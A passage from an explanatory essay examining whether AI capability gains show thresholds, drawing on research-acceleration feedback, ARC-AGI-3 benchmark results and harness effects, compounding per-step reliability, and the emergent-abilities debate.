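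The feedback could have its own critical value, though. Suppose that each time AI ability doubles, research becomes *n* times faster but the remaining ideas become *m* times harder to find. The next doubling then takes *m*/*n* times as long as the last. If *m* is 3 and *n* is 2, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, and progress slows. If *n* is 4 instead, each takes three-quarters as long, and progress keeps accelerating. A one-year average is not enough to tell which case applies to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

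Anthropic's safety policy also contains a "threshold" for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The company sets it at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models and not on what it has observed. Like Keith's 750 cc, the threshold is a cutoff that people chose on a continuous scale, so reaching it does not mean that anything changed at that point.

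### A leap on one benchmark

Individual tests have shown much sharper changes than the aggregate measures. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported that the most capable AI models of the time scored under 1 percent.

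By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of the levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize, which Mowshowitz quotes in his review of the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which Faisal (2026) also reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

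The thirty-point gap between those two results comes from the setup alone. In the standard version, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted version also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories to fit its context window. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that with these two settings an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

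Part of the rise therefore came from better memory rather than better reasoning. This is a small example of the kind of sharp gain that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. It also means that the score of under 1 percent may have understated what the March models could do with a better memory. But better memory does not explain the whole rise, since the standard score also went from almost nothing to 70 percent in eight months.

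### How small gains in reliability become jumps

A steady improvement can look like a jump on any test that gives credit only for a finished task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and the AI has the same chance *p* of getting each step right. The AI then completes the task with probability *p*²⁰. The last column of the table gives the number of steps in a task that the AI has a 50 percent chance of finishing, which is ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

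| Success per step | Success on a 20-step task | Steps at 50 percent success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |

Someone who saw only the middle column would think the AI had suddenly learned to do the task. METR's trend looks much smoother because it tracks the time horizon, the length of the tasks the AI can manage, as in the last column. Cutting the error rate per step from 5 percent to 1 percent makes those tasks about five times as long, so if the error rate halves at regular intervals, the time horizon doubles at regular intervals.

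The jump on the 20-step task still matters to anyone who needs the task done. A system that succeeds once in 87 attempts is useless to them, while one that succeeds four times in five may be very useful. This is a threshold effect in the sense defined at the start, but it occurs at a different point for each task. An AI has a 50 percent chance of completing a 5-step task when it gets 87 percent of steps right, a 20-step task at 96.6 percent, and a 100-step task at 99.3 percent. Because useful tasks vary in length, many separate jumps can add up to a fairly smooth rise in what AI can do overall.

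Real failures are less random than the example assumes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a constant chance of error, nearly all the tasks would have had mixed results. Some failures must come from particular things the model couldn't do, which better reliability alone would not fix. The formula also leaves out an AI's ability to notice and correct its mistakes.

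Researchers debated the same effect in 2022 and 2023 under the name "emergent abilities". Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks, such as arithmetic with several digits, that small language models failed and larger ones could do, with little sign of improvement in between. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these leaps came from the scoring, which gave no credit to an answer with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit, performance improved smoothly with size. Their result showed that scores can jump without a sharp change inside the model, though some jumps may still reflect one.

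### Test scores and general ability

AI's measured acceleration covers a much narrower range of activities than the human jump did. Epoch points out that its three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models directly on the result. METR's November update included work that calls for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. In April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cited a failure rate of over 95 percent on remote freelance projects, though that was before GPT-6.

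AI's abilities are also uneven, which makes any single score hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that had been open for decades, but did badly at the ARC-AGI-3 games. No person has that combination of abilities. Each game is new to the model, so GPT-6 Astra's success at them is some evidence of generality and shows that the recent gains are not confined to familiar kinds of problem. But the games are small, self-contained worlds in which a computer can still check whether the player has won.

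Tests of individuals can also miss the most important difference, as Herrmann's physical tests did with toddlers and chimpanzees. METR's time horizon and ARC-AGI-3 both measure how one system does on one task. Neither measures whether many systems can keep and build on each other's discoveries, although the evidence for a threshold in human history is strongest for that kind of accumulation. The speed-up at Anthropic comes closer to measuring this, because it shows models contributing to their successors, but people still choose which contributions to keep.

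The trends also cannot show whether a further threshold lies ahead. In the simple model of culture, a population that keeps 97 percent of its knowledge and one that keeps 99 percent have almost the same amount after ten generations. Later, the first levels off while the second grows rapidly. An observer who tracked hominin brain volume until 300,000 years ago could have correctly predicted little further growth, but would have had no warning of farming or industry.
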